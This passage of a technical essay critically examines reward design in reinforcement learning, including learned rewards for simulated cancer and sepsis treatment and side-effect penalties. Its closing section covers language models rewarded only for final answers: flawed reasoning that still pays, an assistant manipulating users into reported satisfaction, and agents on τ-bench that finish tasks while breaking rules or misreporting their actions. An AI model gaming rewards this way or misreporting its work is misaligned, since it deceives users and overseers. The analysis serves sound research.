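Finally, the reward model's inputs must reflect the harm. If they include tumour size and dose but no measure of nerve function, two patients with the same sizes and doses get the same return even if only one lost feeling in his hands. The model can still learn to penalize high doses for the damage they tend to cause.

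Some harms don't fit a sum of step rewards even when every step records them. One of Xu and colleagues' goals concerns the highest toxicity reached during treatment. A patient who spends one month at a toxicity of 0.9 has the same peak as one who spends three months there, but a penalty for each month at 0.9 would total three times as much for the second patient. Adding the highest toxicity so far to the state solves this, because the model can then penalize only new peaks. Christiano and colleagues mention a more general option, a reward model that takes the whole sequence as input.

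A reward model that predicts rankings well may still be a poor guide for training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the model is trained to predict comparisons accurately, but the policy uses it to choose actions, and that this mismatch can lead to worse policies.

### Writing the harm in by hand

A designer could skip the judge and subtract the harm directly. Let S be 1 for survival and 0 for death, X the toxicity, and w a weight:

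$$R(\tau) = S(\tau) - w\,X(\tau)$$

Any positive weight on toxicity gives different rewards to two survivors with different toxicity, but the weight is hard to choose. Suppose training can reach two policies, one that saves 30% of patients at an average toxicity of 1.0 and another that saves 20% at 0.4.

| Policy | Survival | Toxicity | Average return at w = 0.1 | Average return at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
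| Aggressive | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gentle | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The two policies have equal returns when w is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1.0 − 0.4), or about 0.167. Above that weight, the designer's reward favors the less toxic policy, even though ten more people in every hundred die under it. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.16 doesn't change which policy has the higher return, but a small further increase past 0.167 does.

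A tiny weight only partly solves the problem. At w = 0.01, the aggressive policy still wins comfortably, and the clean survivor still gets the larger advantage in a group where everyone survives. But the signal is weak in a group that includes a death. If the clean survivor's toxicity is 0.4 and everyone else's is 1.0, the clean and harmful survivals' advantages differ by only 0.014, compared with 0.89 under the learned returns. Even a tiny weight can also put lower toxicity ahead of survival. If the gentle policy saved 29.9% of patients, any weight above 0.0017 would favour it. Many patients would welcome that trade, but a designer who meant to put survival first would have failed.

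*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses medical treatment as an example of a problem with several objectives. It calls the usual cycle of setting weights, training and adjusting a "semi-blind manual process". The engineer has to guess how the weights will affect behaviour, and also ends up making a choice that belongs to the patient. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that patients would find it very hard to give an exact formula for every possible trade-off in advance. One alternative is to train several policies that balance the objectives differently and let the patient choose among their results.

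Maximizing a weighted sum can also rule out compromises. A third policy that saved 26% of patients at a toxicity of 0.8 would beat the aggressive policy only at weights above 0.2 and the gentle one only at weights below 0.15, so it would not be the best choice at any weight. Giving two thirds of patients the aggressive policy and the rest the gentle one would produce better averages, but no patient would receive the compromise treatment.

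The learned returns also imply an exchange rate between survival and harm. If all of the aggressive policy's survivors were harmed and none of the gentle policy's were, the average return would be 1.38 for the aggressive policy and 1.36 for the gentle one. The gentle policy would have the higher average if it saved 21% instead of 20%.

Badly chosen penalties can stop a policy from acting at all. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) tested six sets of weights on a task with penalties for time and for acceleration, and reports that with three of them the agent could learn to avoid the acceleration penalties by doing nothing. The equivalent in the cancer simulator would be to give every patient the lowest dose. Weights also don't carry over reliably between training methods. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), for example, sets its side-effect weight to 10 for two algorithms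 and 2 for a third.

Monthly penalties can also make death score higher than survival, because death ends them. Suppose survival adds 1 to the reward and each month of severe toxicity subtracts 0.25. A patient who survives six months of severe toxicity scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a patient who dies after one month scores −0.25. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where breaking a safety constraint can end the episode and prevent later penalties. It solves this by making every reward term non-negative. For patients, that would mean a monthly bonus for low toxicity, which would stop if the patient died.

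### Constraints

A designer can limit toxicity instead of giving it a fixed penalty, by maximizing survival while keeping average toxicity at or below c. The standard method subtracts λ(X − c) from the return, where X is toxicity, and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. λ rises while average toxicity is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while average toxicity is below it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses this approach to make policies robust to corrupted inputs, and shows that existing methods with a fixed penalty weight are the special case in which the multiplier never changes.

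A doctor may find a toxicity limit easier to state than an exchange rate, but a limit can still reduce survival. In the example with two policies, a limit of 0.4 allows only the gentle one, with 20% survival. A limit of 0.7 allows an even mix of the two, with 25%. Once a policy is safely under the limit, λ falls to zero and the reward is again the same for all survivors.

Reversing the constraint protects survival better. The designer requires a survival rate of at least 30% and minimizes toxicity among the policies that achieve it. This puts survival first when comparing whole policies, but the designer has to know what survival rate is achievable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a related method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, which learns a separate penalty for side effects and minimizes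 it while staying close to the best policy for the main task.

### Penalties for harms that nobody listed

Weights and limits both require someone to name the harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a more general penalty. It compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step. The penalty is the average loss in the ability to reach other states:

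$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(\text{reach}(s'; x) - \text{reach}(s; x),\; 0\bigr)$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of all states, and reach(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. If nerve damage permanently ruled out 30 of 100 otherwise reachable states, the penalty would be 0.30, even if nobody had thought of nerve damage when designing the reward. A month of nausea that left every state reachable would incur no penalty.

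Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve under a set of auxiliary reward functions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts the following amount, multiplied by a weight w:

$$\frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i(s,a) is the best return available under auxiliary reward i after action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. In small grid worlds, the method discouraged side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

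Neither penalty suits medicine well. Withholding chemotherapy lets the tumour grow, so doing nothing is not a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car on a motorway. They also stress that large changes are not necessarily bad. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses, so a dose that saved a patient's life could incur a large penalty for everything it made possible. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, but it counts states regardless of how much each matters to the patient.

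Both methods also need a weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use it to separate acceptable from unacceptable damage. An agent making an omelette should accept the penalty for breaking eggs, but an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase. They consider strict constraints too inflexible because a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the weight, w, so reaching the goal earns 1 − w, and the agent never finishes its task if w is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent acts effectively. For a cancer patient, a high weight could mean no treatment.

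## What the treatment experiments found

Xu and colleagues presented their comparison of learned and hand-written rewards at the 2021 IEEE International Conference on Big Knowledge. Because they used simulated patients, they could treat the same patient in two ways and record the deaths and damage under each. Hospital records never show the same patient under both treatments.

### Two simulated diseases

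The cancer simulator follows a mathematical model that Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng published in 2009. The monthly risk of death rises with tumour size and toxicity. The judge uses one of three written rules: the survival-only rule, the rule that also ranks survivors by final tumour size plus toxicity, and a third that also puts survival first but treats low peak toxicity and a small final tumour as separate aims.

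The sepsis simulator models inflammation after an infection, in six-minute steps over 100 hours. Between hours 5 and 18, the policy can start two-hour sessions of blood purification, up to seven in all. Xu and colleagues chose this window because earlier treatment usually saves the patient and later treatment rarely does. The policy receives 8 of the 19 quantities that drive the disease, and the final value of one of the 19 determines whether the patient has survived. The rule ranks courses of treatment by survival alone, or by survival and then by how few sessions they used.

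The learned reward comes in two forms. In the action-based form, the policy receives the reward model's output r(s,a) for each state and dose. The state-based form scores each state by its best available dose, h(s) = max_a r(s,a), and the policy receives the change in that score since the previous step. Without discounting, the changes over a whole course add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl[h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1})\bigr] = h(s_{T-1}) - h(s_0)$$

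Two treatment courses for the same patient share the starting state s₀, so the state-based return depends only on the patient's condition at the end. This return works like a final reward graded by tumour size and toxicity.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained policies on the conventional ±1 survival reward. For an "ensemble" version, they trained two such policies and kept the one that did better on a separate set of patients. Two other policies used hand-written rewards covering several goals. One used the monthly rewards from the 2009 model, and the other used a weighted sum of survival and side effects, with the weights chosen by grid search.

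The last learning method in the comparison comes from an earlier experiment on simulated cancer treatment. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, argue that numerical rewards are often unavailable, or that designers define them arbitrarily to suit the algorithm. Their method simulates the available actions several times and trains the policy to rank those with better outcomes higher, without fitting a reward function.

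### The cancer results

The table gives averages over ten training runs with different random seeds, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dose of 0.1 | 4.89% ± 0.68 | 3.72 ± 0.03 |
| Random doses | 17.81% ± 0.91 | 2.23 ± 0.04 |
| Hand-written monthly rewards | 18.84% ± 5.77 | 2.28 ± 0.66 |
| Constant dose of 0.4 | 19.91% ± 0.58 | 2.22 ± 0.04 |
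| Ranking of actions (2012 method) | 21.79% ± 0.64 | 2.21 ± 0.07 |
| ±1 reward | 26.96% ± 3.02 | 1.16 ± 0.48 |
| ±1 reward, better of two policies | 27.38% ± 3.32 | 1.14 ± 0.49 |
| Grid-searched weights | 28.98% ± 3.42 | 0.66 ± 0.45 |
| State-based, survival judged | 30.54% ± 3.46 | 0.68 ± 0.45 |
| Action-based, survival and side effects judged | 31.33% ± 1.18 | 0.39 ± 0.02 |
| Action-based, survival judged | 31.52% ± 1.38 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |
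| State-based, survival and side effects judged | 31.72% ± 1.08 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |

All four learned rewards beat the ±1 reward on both survival and side effects. With the action-based reward and a judge that also ranked side effects, survival rose from 26.96% to 31.33%, and the side-effect score fell from 1.16 to 0.39.

But the score in the last column reflects more than drug damage. The lowest constant dose has the worst score, presumably because it leaves large tumours. A policy can therefore improve its score by treating the cancer more aggressively, and the table doesn't report the score's two parts separately. It is also unclear from the caption whether the average includes patients who died. If it does, the score partly measures how ill patients were at death, as well as how treatment left the survivors.

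The score falls from 1.16 to 0.46 when the judge compares survival alone, and to 0.39 when it also ranks side effects. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore comes from a judge whose rankings ignore side effects.

### Why survival rankings alone lowered the side effects

Under the ±1 reward, the best policy is the one that saves the most patients. Training on that reward produced a policy that saves 27%, while others in the same simulator save over 31%, so training stopped short of the maximum. The two policies' survival rates differ by more than four percentage points, so a tie in survival can't explain the 0.70.

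Another test by Xu and colleagues also points to the training process. They trained policies on many combinations of reward sizes for survival and death, with each size between 1 and 100. The best combinations lay in a different part of the range for each of three random seeds. As with ±15 and ±100, changing the sizes does not change the direction of the exact gradient and mainly affects how large each training step is. They conclude that the policies settled in different local optima depending on the seed.

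A learned reward may train better partly because luck affects it less. For a patient with a 30% chance of survival, the ±1 return has a standard deviation of 0.92, and two patients with identical tumours, toxicity and doses can score +1 and −1. The reward model gives the same reward to identical months, so luck affects the return only through how the patient's condition develops and whether death ends the course early.

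Results from hospital records suggest that methods trained only on a final reward are poor at identifying patients who are about to die. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* used records of 18,472 sepsis patients to train a value-based method on ±1 rewards. The median value for patients within 24 hours of death was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own method estimates the risk of death in each hour and replaces the fixed discount with the chance of surviving that hour. Its values separated dying patients from survivors much more clearly. The paper notes that "not all survivors are the same", since many return to hospital or die early, but its objective is still the probability of leaving intensive care alive. A better estimate of the risk of death can therefore improve training without distinguishing between survivors whose later health differs.

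The monthly timing of the learned reward may also have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The hand-written monthly rewards from the 2009 model did little better than random doses. The state-based reward, whose sum depends only on where treatment starts and ends, reached the highest survival rate in the table.

Training two policies against each other also mattered. Xu and colleagues replaced the second policy with weaker opponents and measured the first policy's survival rate. Survival was highest against another policy trained on the learned reward, lower against a policy trained on ±1, lower still against a constant dose, and lowest against random doses. They suggest that evenly matched courses produce more accurate rewards, which in turn produce better policies. Survival also dropped when both policies shared one network, perhaps because their courses became too similar. Having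 two attempts isn't enough by itself, since keeping the better of two ±1 policies (the ensemble in the table) raised survival by only 0.4 points.

The simulator links survival to the side-effect score. The monthly risk of death depends on tumour size and toxicity, so a policy that lowers both will save more patients. The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns of the table. A method that trained better on survival should therefore also improve the side-effect score.

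The same link affects what the reward model learns from survival rankings. Its inputs are tumour size, toxicity and dose, so it has to predict deaths from those, or from the shorter records of patients who died. A survivor with a large tumour and high toxicity resembles the patients who died, so the model may assign them a lower return than a healthier survivor, even though the judge labels the two a tie. Training on these ties tends to shrink the gap, but the model can remove it completely only if it can tell from its inputs exactly who lived. A reward learned from survival alone can therefore penalize some side effects, in proportion to how well they predict death.

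Xu and colleagues could have separated these explanations by training a policy on the simulator's probability of survival instead of the sampled outcome, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. It would have removed much of the luck from the reward without requiring a judge, a reward model or a second policy.

### What ranking the survivors added

Comparing the two action-based policies is the best test of the judge's contribution. Their survival rates, 31.52% and 31.33%, differ by less than the random variation between runs. Their side-effect scores, 0.46 and 0.39, differ by about three and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. So a judge that ranked side effects lowered the score by about 15% at practically the same survival rate. An outcome-only reward couldn't have distinguished these two policies.

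The state-based policies show a larger fall, from 0.68 to 0.43, but that comparison is much noisier. The averages and standard deviations for the survival-only version would fit nine runs that reached 31.7% survival with a score of 0.53 and one failed run that reached 20.2% with a score of 2.03. Other combinations would fit as well, but such a failed run would have done about as well as a constant dose of 0.4. If this reconstruction is right, much of the fall comes from having one fewer failed run.

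Ranking survivors may have added little because few pairs contained two survivors. If 31% of patients survive and the outcomes of the two courses are independent, both patients survive in about 10% of pairs, exactly one survives in 43%, and both die in 48%. Only the pairs with two survivors give the reward model direct information about side effects. In a disease with 90% survival, 81% of pairs would have two survivors, and ranking them could add much more.

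Because so many pairs are tied, how they are handled makes a large difference. When Xu and colleagues left ties out of the training data, only about 2,000 of every 10,000 pairs remained. The reward model then predicted odds of 3 to 1 between courses that the judge had rated equal, a gap of 1.10 in predicted return, and survival was poor. Labelling each tie as 0.5 brought the predictions close to even odds and raised survival above 30%. This experiment used the survival-only goal, so it shows that false distinctions between equal outcomes can damage a policy. It doesn't test what happens when the judge wrongly rates a clean survival and a harmful one as equal.

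To check what the reward model had learned, Xu and colleagues plotted the learned return of each test patient. Patients who died had returns close to zero, and survivors usually had much higher ones. The model had also learned to distinguish among survivors, whose returns fell as the sum of tumour size and toxicity rose.

It is less clear how much of that slope came from the judge. The plots of survivors cover the two goals that include side effects but not the survival-only goal. Tumour size and toxicity predict death, so a reward learned from survival alone might show a similar but weaker slope. Without a plot for the survival-only goal, the evidence that the judge added information about harm that survival leaves out rests mainly on the difference between 0.46 and 0.39.

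### When the side effects conflict

Higher doses shrink tumours more but are also more toxic. Under the goal that treats peak toxicity and final tumour size separately, the learned rewards gave the highest survival rates. Compared with the other methods, they reduced one of the two harms but increased the other, which Xu and colleagues regard as expected. The learned return still fell as toxicity rose, so it reflected toxicity to some extent, but ranking the treatment courses did not remove the trade-off between the two harms.

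The same goal was hard to reach with hand-written weights. Xu and colleagues gave survival, tumour size and toxicity weights of 1, 2, 4 or 8 each, which makes 64 combinations but only 37 distinct ratios. Many of the resulting policies kept tumours small or toxicity low but saved few patients. The researchers conclude that a policy trained on weighted sums can hardly learn to put survival first.

The grid supports a narrower conclusion, because the weight on survival was never more than eight times the weight on either other term. A heavier weight might have protected survival better. In the main results, the best weighted sum came fairly close to the learned rewards, with 28.98% survival and a score of 0.66. The action-based reward that included judgments of side effects was better by about two standard errors in each column. The large spread among the grid-searched runs would again be consistent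 with one failed run in ten. Part of the learned reward's advantage may therefore be that its training fails less often, which is useful but is little evidence of how it weighs harm.

### Fewer sessions for simulated sepsis

In the sepsis simulator, the judge measures burden by the number of blood purification sessions. Compared with a hand-written reward, the action-based reward lowered the average number by 6.79% and the state-based reward lowered it by 14.50%, while survival rose slightly. Since no patient can have more than seven sessions, these reductions are at most about half a session and one session per patient, respectively. A weighted sum of survival and sessions led to the fewest sessions, but more patients died.

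This is in one way a better test than the cancer experiment, because the designers added the number of sessions as a separate drawback, whereas toxicity affects the risk of death in the cancer simulator. There is no obvious reason why a policy that saves more patients would use fewer sessions. But the reported percentages compare the learned rewards with a hand-written one, not with a learned reward whose judge ignored the sessions. They therefore don't show how much of the reduction came from better training, which accounted for the larger part of the improvement in the cancer experiment.

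Xu and colleagues also reused the reward model they had trained on two-hour sessions to train policies for four-hour sessions. Survival started higher than with a reward learned from scratch. The reward model had evidently captured something about the disease that also applied beyond the original treatment, though both tasks used the same simulator and goal.

### Grades from discharge summaries

Records of real patients lack exact toxicity scores and a second course of treatment for comparison, so Tan and colleagues looked for judgements of patients' condition in discharge summaries, where doctors describe how a hospital stay went. They used 25,370 intensive care stays for sepsis at a Boston hospital, of which 3,877 ended in death and 21,493 in survival. They had a language model grade each stay from 1 to 5 based on its summary.

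Grades 1 and 2 are deaths, after either a rapid collapse or a long decline. Survivors get grades 3 to 5. A patient who leaves with a new, lasting need for dialysis or a ventilator would usually get a 3. Partial recovery with serious remaining illness gets a 4, and good recovery with little lasting damage gets a 5.

The reward model learns from pairs of stays with different grades. Its loss is a modified version of the Bradley–Terry loss. For a stay i with a higher grade than stay j,

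$$\text{loss}_{ij} = (y_i - y_j)\,\eta_i\eta_j\,\log\Bigl(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j))}\Bigr), \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + \alpha\,(y_i - y_j)$$

where y is the grade and η, between 0 and 1, is the language model's rating of how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. A pair of grades 5 and 3 counts twice as much as a pair of grades 5 and 4 with the same ratings. The margin m also pushes their returns further apart.

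This loss treats the five grades as evenly spaced, an assumption that ordinary comparisons don't need. The step from death after a long decline to survival on a ventilator therefore counts the same as the step from partial to good recovery, though patients might well value these two steps differently. The designers' choice of grades now also affects how strongly the reward separates the outcomes.

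To check the language model's grades, three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with the clinicians about as closely as they agreed with each other. It gave exactly the same grade as a clinician 72% of the time, compared with 74% between clinicians. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.910 between the language model and the clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians.

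These figures cover all five grades, though, and the summaries generally make clear whether the patient died. The disagreements that matter for telling survivors apart are between a 3 and a 4 or between a 4 and a 5, and the kappa gives these little weight because they are only one grade wide. Agreement on survivors alone would be a harder test, but it isn't reported separately.

The learned reward rose steadily with the grade on patients the model hadn't trained on, with a rank correlation of 0.63. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the grades and trained again, the correlations between the reward and clinical outcomes almost disappeared, which shows that those correlations came from the grades.

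The reward also correlated more strongly with where patients went after hospital than a mortality reward did (0.59 compared with 0.41). That result is partly circular, because the summaries state where the patient went and the prompt tells the language model how to factor that into the grade.

### Evaluating policies that have treated nobody

Tan and colleagues trained policies on the learned reward and on several standard ones, including a reward for survival alone. They trained every policy with the same value-based method for fixed records, so the experiment compares rewards and does not test the policy gradient. No patient received any policy's doses, so the researchers measured how far the doctors' doses were from the policy's and checked whether patients did worse when the difference was larger.

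Besides mortality, the main outcome was organ-support-free days, the number of days in the first week when a patient was alive and needed no vasopressors, ventilator or dialysis. The group also trained and tested policies on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The table shows how much each outcome changes when the distance grows by one standard deviation, after adjustment for age, severity and several other measures at the start.

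| Outcome | Boston, graded reward | Boston, survival reward | Amsterdam, graded reward | Amsterdam, survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ-support-free days | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.79 | +5.12 | +5.64 | +4.44 |
| Log-odds of death in hospital | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.54 | +0.58 |
| Intravenous fluid per four hours (ml) | +61 | +18 | +50 | +18 |

The two rewards look similar on mortality. In Boston, a one-unit larger distance was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death for either policy. The policy trained on grades had the stronger association with organ-support-free days. The gap between the policies was 0.22 days in Boston, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and 0.07 days in Amsterdam, where they do. This pattern is consistent with the grades adding information about recovery without sacrificing survival.

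Confounding could also produce this pattern. Doctors give large doses to very ill patients, and these patients do badly. A policy that recommended low doses for everyone would be closer to the doctors' choices in mild cases than in severe ones. Patients whose treatment differed most from the policy would then have worse outcomes even if its advice were useless. Tan and colleagues adjust for initial severity, but patients can deteriorate afterwards, and doctors respond to that too.

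The random policy in the same study picks uniformly among the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, so its recommendations are worthless. Yet a larger distance from it was associated with 0.21 more organ-support-free days in Boston, and with shock that resolved 4.17 hours sooner. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent, but both of these have p-values below 0.001.

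The likely explanation is that giving neither drug is at one end of the dose range, so it is farther from a random choice on average (about 3.2 levels) than giving the middle level of both (about 1.9). Distance from the random policy therefore identifies lightly treated patients, who tend to be healthier.

The results for treatment burden are hard to interpret for the same reason. The policy trained on grades favours minimal treatment for milder cases, and distance from a low-dose policy largely measures how much treatment the doctor gave. Greater distance will therefore go with more fluid almost by construction. Organ-support-free days also overlap with the treatment given, because a day on vasopressors can't count as one. These results don't establish that following the policy would have spared anyone the treatment or the organ support.

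Tan and colleagues state that their analysis finds associations, not causal effects. Luo, Pan and Watkinson (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* that work in this field uses inconsistent and possibly inconclusive measures and lacks naive baselines. For the discharge-summary study, a useful naive baseline would be a policy that always recommends the lowest dose. If distance from that policy predicted outcomes as well as distance from the policy trained on grades did, there would be little reason to credit the grades.

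Xu and colleagues compare two courses of treatment for one simulated patient, so the ranking depends on the treatment and on chance. Tan and colleagues compare different patients, which makes the effect of treatment harder to isolate. A grade of 5 may reflect good treatment, a mild infection or a strong constitution. Their reward model receives 48 clinical measurements and can adjust for some of this, but not for illness that the measurements miss. It penalizes high doses for mild cases, which could be because those doses harm patients or because doctors gave them to patients who were sicker than they looked.

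### A return that does not measure survival

The *medR* study by Xu, Habib and colleagues argues more directly against mortality rewards. It covers 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis. For each group, language models write candidate reward functions, and an automatic procedure selects one. The functions reward improvement in a patient's measurements and subtract a penalty for each dose, so the milder of two treatments with the same effect scores higher. A language model writes this penalty explicitly, so it is not learned from comparing survivors.

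The researchers estimate each policy's average return from the records, giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. For sepsis, the policy trained on a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death had an estimated return of −45.3. The estimate was −13.1 for a policy trained on changes in organ function and −12.4 for the best *medR* policy. Xu, Habib and colleagues take such results as evidence that a mortality reward is a poor training signal.

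The returns in these figures are scores on a separate reward function that the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the evaluation, not measures of survival. None of the policies trained on this function, and using it for all of them makes their scores comparable. However, a policy trained for survival could score badly on it without causing any more deaths. The doctors scored −54.5 on the same function, worse than every trained policy. This might mean that all the policies, including the one trained on mortality, treat sepsis better than the doctors did, but it could as easily mean that the function rewards things the doctors weren't trying to achieve.

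The dialysis results don't fit the argument either. The mortality-trained policy scored −34.95 and the best *medR* policy scored −34.73, with confidence intervals more than 30 points wide.

Xu, Habib and colleagues also measure how often each policy agrees with the doctors of patients who survived, and they treat high agreement as a sign that a policy has learned safe and effective treatment. For sepsis, the best *medR* policy chose the same combination of doses at 27.7% of steps, and the mortality-trained policy at 25.4%. But the measure counts all survivors equally, so matching doses that ruined a patient's kidneys raises a policy's score as much as matching doses that left another patient well.

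## Language models rewarded for the final result

A language model rewarded only for its final answer to a mathematics problem can take a wrong step and still answer correctly. That wrong step is like toxicity in a patient who survives. For a model that uses tools, such as a booking system or a file store, the equivalent is damage it does while completing the task.

### Right answers with wrong steps

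In an early measurement, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One version started from five worked examples and then learned from final answers alone. In each of several rounds, the model attempted each problem 96 times, the researchers discarded the attempts with wrong answers, and the model learned to imitate the rest. This method treats successes the same way a policy gradient does, though it is not one, because a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step enters the training data just as a sound one does. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people.

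Human raters then went through 200 correctly answered problems per model and looked for wrong steps.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The raters often disagreed. The error rates in the top two rows are 7.9% and 4.8% if we count only the errors that both raters marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% if we count every error that either rater marked. The first row's rate is higher on both counts, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

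One of the faulty solutions, which the researchers picked as a bad example, concerns a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly calculates that he uses six masks a day. It then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but it multiplies by two days and gets the right answer, 12, so the nonsensical statement does not lower its reward.

Only one of the models in the top two rows had human solutions to copy, so those rows don't show that rewarding answers makes steps worse. The last row is a closer test because it adds final-answer training to the model that had already learned from human solutions. Wrong answers fell by two points, while wrong steps among the correct answers rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from noise. Final-answer training apparently left faulty steps about as common as before.

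Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. All its labels concerned final answers. Yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and with its own kind of label only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained a language model on these predictions instead of on the answers themselves, wrong steps among correct answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (Both models also used a reward model to choose among their attempts, which is why 12.4% is lower than the 19.8% above.)

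The reward model learned to penalise the harm because the harm predicted failure, as it did in the survival-only rankings in the cancer simulator. Uesato and colleagues caution that mathematics is unusually favourable for this kind of learning. A wrong step in mathematics tends to spoil the answer, but in other tasks bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

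### When sound reasoning succeeds more often

The optimistic view of answer-only training has a theorem behind it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, divide a model's responses to a problem into those with sound reasoning, a share p, and those with flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning ends in the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

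$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is the identity that Liu, Chen and colleagues proved for any marked subset of a group, with sound reasoning as the mark and α − β as the difference in success rates. If sound reasoning succeeds more often, training favours it on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

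Suppose half the responses have sound reasoning, and that 90% of the sound responses and 30% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. Then 60% of all responses are right, and the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is 0.49. Sound responses get an average advantage of +0.61 and flawed ones −0.61. But every response with the right answer gets +0.82, whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. The average for flawed responses is negative only because 70% of them reach a wrong answer and get −1.22.

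The average for flawed responses also combines flaws that affect the answer to different degrees. Suppose a quarter of the flawed responses skip a case that rarely affects the answer and are right 90% of the time, while the other three quarters are right only 10% of the time. Flawed responses as a whole still succeed 30% of the time and average −0.61, but those that skip the case average +0.61, the same as sound ones. Training would therefore reinforce skipping the case while removing the flaws that usually lead to wrong answers.

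Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail. If a model picked up a mistaken habit before this training that happens to give right answers, the reward would strengthen it. They suggest human feedback as one remedy. They also use the same formula to explain why developers saw responses grow longer while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained on rule-checked answers. If longer responses are right more often, training makes responses longer, including on simple problems where the extra text is wasted.

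Their experiments compare Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with a version that other researchers had trained on final answers. A common test gives each model many attempts at a problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. As the number of attempts grows, the original model catches up with the trained one and sometimes overtakes it, which had led some researchers to conclude that the training adds no new ability. But more attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that guesses right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts.

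Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model led on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions, which the training problems didn't include. The judge was a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had it check every solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

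They also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning behind them. That share rose from the earliest steps onward, as the theorem predicts. After 180 steps, almost every attempt at the easier training questions reached the right answer, but a substantial fraction of those attempts still contained flawed reasoning. Because nearly all attempts at these questions now earned the same reward, they provided almost no further training signal. On the harder questions, correct answers increased faster than the share of them with sound reasoning.

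These findings are compatible with the older ones on school problems. Answer-only training can improve reasoning considerably as long as bad reasoning is causing wrong answers, but it has little effect on flaws that don't change the answer.

### Finished tasks and broken rules

Outside mathematics, a model can often finish a task while doing parts of it badly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success" and measures it on τ-bench, where a language model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent changes bookings or orders through software tools while another model plays the customer. The benchmark's own score depends mainly on the result, such as whether the right booking ends up in the database.

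The researchers added six checks on how the agent got there:

- whether its actions followed the company's rules
- whether it described those rules correctly
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data such as prices and dates accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

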